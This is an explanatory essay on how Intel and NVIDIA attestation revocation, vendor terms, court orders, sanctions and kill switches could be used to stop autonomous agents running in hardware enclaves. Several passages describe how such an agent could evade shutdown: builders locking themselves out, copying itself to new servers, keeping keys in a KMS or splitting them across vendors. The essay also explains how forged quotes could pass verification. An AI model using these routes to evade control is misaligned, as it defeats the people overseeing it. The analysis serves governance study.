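Intel's published instructions include a procedure that gives a server a new identity. The operator selects "SGX Factory Reset" in the BIOS, the processors establish new shared keys, and the operator registers the server with Intel again to get new certificates. Intel's setup guide requires registration for Xeon Scalable servers, even those with only one processor. Intel recommends the same reset for servers stuck out of date, which is a different problem from a leaked key.

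The reset also changes the PIID. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset whenever a server changes owner, so that earlier ownership statements no longer match the machine. In their post, the Ritual employee presents the reset as a way to recover after TEE.fail and argues that quotes forged under the old identity would fail a check against current ownership statements.

That works only if verifiers stop accepting the old statement. Anyone who copied the old key can still use the old certificate, which contains the PIID listed in the old statement. The draft has no mechanism for revoking a single statement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. The forged quotes could keep passing until the statement expired or Intel revoked the old certificate. The hosting company could revoke the certificate it signs statements with, but that would cancel every statement signed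 under it. To limit the damage, the draft suggests using separate signing authorities for different groups of servers or customers.

An operator whose key has leaked needs Intel to revoke the old certificates and issue new ones. Intel can refuse to register a processor that it has marked as revoked, but it is unclear whether revoking a PCK certificate also marks the processors. If the processors are not marked, a host could keep a revoked agent's server in use by resetting it and registering it under a new identity. Otherwise, the host would have to replace the processors.

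A reset would not protect the new key from the same physical attack, so the operator would also have to secure the server. Elod asked whether a physical inspection and a locked enclosure, combined with Intel's procedure, would be enough.

An agent on the server would have to restart and could lose any data it had sealed there. To survive the reset, it would need a copy of its keys elsewhere, such as in a KMS. With that copy, it could move to another server without waiting for the reset.

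## Who could order a vendor to act, and what would it cost?

The revocations that Intel has publicly explained involved compromised keys. No vendor is known to have revoked a machine because of what a program on it did. Intel's contracts give it much more freedom to revoke, and a government that wanted an agent stopped could try to make Intel or NVIDIA do so. Courts and sanctions officials have power over such companies, but how far that power applies to attestation is largely untested.

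### What the vendors' terms allow

Intel (2023) sets the terms for the services that issue PCK certificates and supply collateral. Users may not use the services for anything unlawful, break export laws or give material support to a US-listed terrorist organisation. Intel may cut off a user for breaking the terms or "at any time in Intel's sole discretion", and it can discontinue the services without notice.

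These terms bind whoever uses the services, either the agent's host or the relying party that checks its quotes. Ending their access is a poor way to stop an agent, because the host's existing certificates would stay valid and the relying party would only stop receiving new revocation lists.

A less obvious clause, which could matter more, licenses users to copy and use Intel's files only in their own internal attestation services. Read literally, this doesn't cover a company that puts collateral on a blockchain for anyone to use, unless Intel has separately agreed. Intel is not known to have objected to this practice.

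Intel (2025) has stricter rules for Trust Authority, the service that checks attestation quotes for customers. Customers may not use it to harass or harm anyone, or to impersonate another person. Intel may end the agreement "for any reason, or no reason at all" with written notice, and may suspend customers to comply with local law.

These are the current Intel rules that come closest to covering a program's behaviour. Suppose a KMS uses Trust Authority to check an agent's quotes, and the agent starts sending people threats. Intel could argue that the KMS's owner was using Trust Authority to help the agent harass people, and close the owner's account. The agent could then not get its keys after a restart unless the owner switched to another verifier. Every other agent that relied on that KMS would have the same problem.

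NVIDIA (2025) requires a paid licence for commercial use, so the operator of an agent that sells its work and relies on free attestation may be breaching NVIDIA's conditions no matter how well the agent behaves.

### When Intel chose who could run enclaves

Intel once had a more direct way to stop a program. According to a 2018 Intel white paper, an SGX enclave in a released product would load only if its developer was on a list that Intel kept. To get on the list, a developer signed a licence, built an empty enclave, signed it with its own key and sent Intel the signature details. The computer loaded an enclave only if its code matched the signed measurement and Intel had approved the signer.

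Intel's *Software and Services License Agreement*, the contract behind this system, barred developers from using SGX for spying or in violation of human rights law. Intel could remove a developer from the list for breaking its guidelines, to comply with "applicable laws or legal requests", or if it reasonably believed that suspension was "reasonably prudent or necessary". So Intel could act on what a program did, even if the program's keys were safe and the machines running it were fully patched.

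Intel could suspend a developer immediately, and the developer could object only afterwards. Senior managers from both companies then had five business days to settle the dispute. If they failed, executives had another ten before either side could pursue other remedies. A developer might have gone three weeks without being able to launch a new enclave.

A suspension could have taken longer to reach individual machines. According to Intel, the software tried to download the current list each time a computer restarted, and used the list supplied with the application if that failed. A host could probably have continued to load a banned enclave by blocking the download.

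Little of this control remains. According to the Fedora Project, Linux no longer restricts who can sign an enclave, because newer firmware lets Linux change the list of approved signers to match whatever enclave it is loading. Intel requires no commercial licence if a third party approves the launch and the developer does not use Intel's attestation service. TDX has no list of approved signers for virtual machines, so Intel could not have blocked TEE_HEE this way.

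### What a government could demand

No government is publicly known to have ordered Intel or NVIDIA to revoke an attestation, but cases involving other companies give some idea of what might happen if one did.

Courts can make a company surrender its keys. In 2013 a US federal court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email provider, to hand over the private keys that protected all its customers' connections, because investigators wanted to monitor one account. The court sealed the proceedings, and Lavabit's owner closed the service.

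It is less clear whether a court can make a company use its abilities on the government's behalf. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after unlocking the phone another way, so no higher court settled the question. Adding a certificate to a revocation list would take far less work than writing that software. But Intel could object that relying parties use the list to learn which machines are insecure, so the order would force it to mislead them.

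The US government has a well-established power to impose sanctions. American companies generally may not do business with people and firms on the US Treasury's list, so Intel would probably have to stop issuing certificates to a listed hosting company, but it is unclear whether it would also have to revoke the certificates it had already issued.

An agent without an owner would be harder to sanction. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that obscure where cryptocurrency payments come from. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the contracts nobody could change or control were not property that the Treasury could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But an enclave agent runs on a server that somebody owns, so officials could sanction that person or company.

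Export controls could also interrupt certification. Intel treats all information from its attestation services as subject to US export law. A rule against exports to a company might therefore prevent Intel from certifying that company's servers or sending it new collateral. An agent already running on one of those servers would be affected mainly at the next security update, when the server would need a new certificate.

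### Could a government demand the keys in secret?

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a Ritual employee, argues that governments could defeat enclaves through secret legal demands. Its example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that usually comes with a gag order. The post says the government issued more than 11,000 in 2023.

The argument is that a government could read what an enclave protects, without the customer finding out, by compelling two companies to help. The cloud company would alter the firmware and network connections around the enclave, and the chip maker would disclose that machine's signing keys. The keys would be available because Intel and AMD "almost certainly" retain the root keys of every processor they ship.

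The author calls the second part "speculative but structurally sound". National security letters don't fit it well, because the laws behind them cover specified customer records, mainly those of communications companies, banks and credit agencies. A sealed court order like the one Lavabit received seems a more plausible way to obtain a signing key.

Whether Intel has the keys depends partly on how the operator registered the machine. Intel keeps the root keys of multi-processor servers that register directly, but says it does not keep them for servers registered indirectly. Software normally calculates a public key from the private one, so someone with a server's root keys could probably recover its private PCK.

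The PCK certificate has a field, CachedKeys, that indicates whether Intel has stored the machine's root keys. A cautious relying party could refuse machines whose keys are stored, but it would have to trust Intel's statement that it had deleted the others. Intel also no longer documents the Root Provisioning Key, from which the PCK derives, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* (2024).

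A government with a machine's private PCK might prefer to leave the certificate valid. It could forge a quote containing the agent's measurement, send it to the agent's KMS and receive a copy of the wallet key. The agent would keep running and its attestation would still pass, but the government could empty the wallet. This would not work against an agent that generated its wallet key inside its own enclave, because no KMS would have a copy to release.

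### Kill switches and the dispute over NVIDIA's chips

Revoking a certificate has an effect only if someone checks it. Some policymakers and hardware governance researchers have proposed controls that work inside the chip instead. In one design, often called offline licensing, a chip stops working normally unless its owner regularly obtains a new signed licence.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that in 2025 a US lawmaker proposed requiring AI chips to verify their location and restricting when they could start up, to prevent smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, focused on locating exported chips. Neither proposal had become law when NVIDIA publicly responded to the idea in August 2025.

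By then, China had raised the opposite concern. In late July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and a remote shutdown function in NVIDIA's chips.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* answered that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. According to TweakTown, NVIDIA objects that permanent hardware controls would create security risks and undermine trust, while software features under the user's control would not.

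Revoking a GPU's certificate does not switch the GPU off, which is consistent with NVIDIA's denial but doesn't prove it. The nearest thing to a kill switch is an unchangeable start-up script that requires attestation, which an agent's builders create themselves.

### The case for a vendor backstop

Some agents may have no operator a victim or a court can reach. Builders can lock themselves out, as TEE_HEE's did, and a hosting company may be anonymous or based in a country that ignores foreign requests. An agent that could pay for servers and copy itself to new ones might keep running after any single host shut it down. Intel and NVIDIA, by contrast, are large companies that courts can find, and their attestation verdicts affect every relying party that checks them.

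The threat of revocation might also give builders who want strict customers a reason to include a way to shut the agent down, since they could otherwise lose those customers in a dispute with the vendor.

The argument is weaker when the agent is deliberately evasive, because Intel can't find the right server without one of the agent's quotes. If an agent publishes its quotes and its host is known, the host can usually stop the agent faster than Intel can.

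Hardware-governance researchers also see uses for enclaves that don't involve shutting anything down. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, discusses proposals to use confidential virtual machines to prove facts about AI systems. A developer could show that it had run a particular evaluation or deployed a particular model without giving inspectors access to everything. These schemes require everyone involved to trust the vendor's signatures, so they could suffer if vendors also used those signatures to act against programs.

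### The case against

Giving vendors this role would let one company influence enclaves that have nothing to do with the dispute. Intel cannot revoke a single program's attestation, so revocation would also affect others using the same server. They would have little recourse, because Intel limits its liability to $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous six months for the certification services, and generally to $25,000 for Trust Authority.

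Revocation would also become harder to interpret. Today, a relying party that finds a certificate on Intel's list has good reason to think somebody has copied the key and could be forging quotes. If Intel also listed machines because of an agent's conduct, the relying party could not tell from the listing alone whether the machine was unsafe. The standard for revocation lists has separate reason codes for compromised keys and withdrawn privileges, so Intel could mark the two cases differently, but verifiers that reject every listed certificate would still treat them alike.

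Relying parties that disagreed with Intel's decisions might stop checking its revocation lists, which would make everyone less safe. Suppose 40 key services enforce Intel's list, and Intel revokes a server because of something an agent posted online. Ten of the services object and stop checking the list. A month later someone steals the key of a different server, and Intel revokes it promptly. The ten services still accept the thief's forged quotes, while the other 30 reject them.

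Builders who feared revocation could choose a KMS from the start that never checks vendor revocation lists. Revocation would then have the most effect on people who had followed good security practice.

The vendors have commercial reasons to stay out of such disputes. Customers buy confidential computing partly to protect their data from demands that cloud companies might have to obey. The Ritual employee's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, as saying its purpose is to make compelled disclosure "technically too expensive". She argues that a company would be foolish to turn on its customers, since a single whistleblower could ruin its business. The Chinese regulator's summons suggests that suspicion alone can hurt a vendor.

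### Logging what vendors sign

One proposed check is a public log of everything Intel signs, similar to the logs web browsers use to catch improperly issued website certificates. Anyone could add a signed revocation list or TCB Info file, but nobody could remove one. Verifiers would refuse any file not in the log.

Without a log, errors can be hard to notice. In August 2023, after a processor flaw called Downfall became public, developers found that Intel's service gave different answers for the same processor class. It returned the new file if a letter in the class code was lower case and the old, insecure file if the letter was a capital. The developers tried to save the responses in the Internet Archive, but it could not handle the request.

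A log would make it difficult for Intel to send one verifier a different revocation list from the one everyone else gets. A government could keep its reasons secret, but it couldn't hide the new entry. Automata's on-chain store already provides some of this because a blockchain preserves what people post to it, but it records only the classes and lists that somebody chooses to post.

Logging wouldn't prevent a revocation or reveal who had asked for it. It also wouldn't record some other actions Intel could take, such as refusing to issue a certificate, because a refusal produces no file. A log could include the reference measurements that NVIDIA publishes as files, but NVIDIA answers status requests one certificate at a time. To detect inconsistent answers, verifiers would have to save the signed responses and compare them.

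### Adding other endorsers

Hosting companies could also vouch for machines through Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. This would not reduce Intel's power, because if a relying party required signatures from both Intel and the host, either company could exclude an agent.

The endorsement could limit Intel's power only if relying parties accepted it even when Intel's verdict was negative. They would then be trusting the hosting company, which courts can also compel. The Ritual employee acknowledges in the post that relying on endorsements means trusting the endorser. A reader objected that the post recommended a few cloud providers after explaining why enclaves could not withstand governments. The employee replied that endorsements address physical attacks and that the threat from governments remains.

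The same post recommends splitting secrets with multi-party computation, which lets several machines use a key jointly without any of them holding all of it. An agent could divide its wallet key among enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon so that any two could sign a payment. If Intel revoked its machines, the other two could still sign. This setup would be slower and use more network traffic, and the agent would still be vulnerable if two vendors acted together.

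### Building open hardware

Some developers want processors that do not depend on Intel, AMD or a cloud company. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working towards hardware with published designs that outsiders can inspect. One part of the project is a chip that regenerates its signing key from tiny manufacturing variations in its silicon instead of storing the key. An attacker who tries to probe the chip is likely to destroy those variations.

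The Ritual employee's post describes these as research programmes that will take years and cost millions of dollars. The signing chip alone is a four-year project, and the full enclave processor still needs a feasibility study. Flashbots' *Explore alternative TEE designs* also says an open enclave "will take time". Flashbots wants to try existing academic designs in the meantime, but says nobody has really tried to build on them.

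Open hardware would still need a way to reject stolen keys. Somebody would have to record which chips were genuine and which keys had leaked, and whoever kept that record could exclude an agent's machine just as Intel can. The designers could spread the decision among several parties and publish each change, which might make misuse harder but would also slow the response to a real theft.
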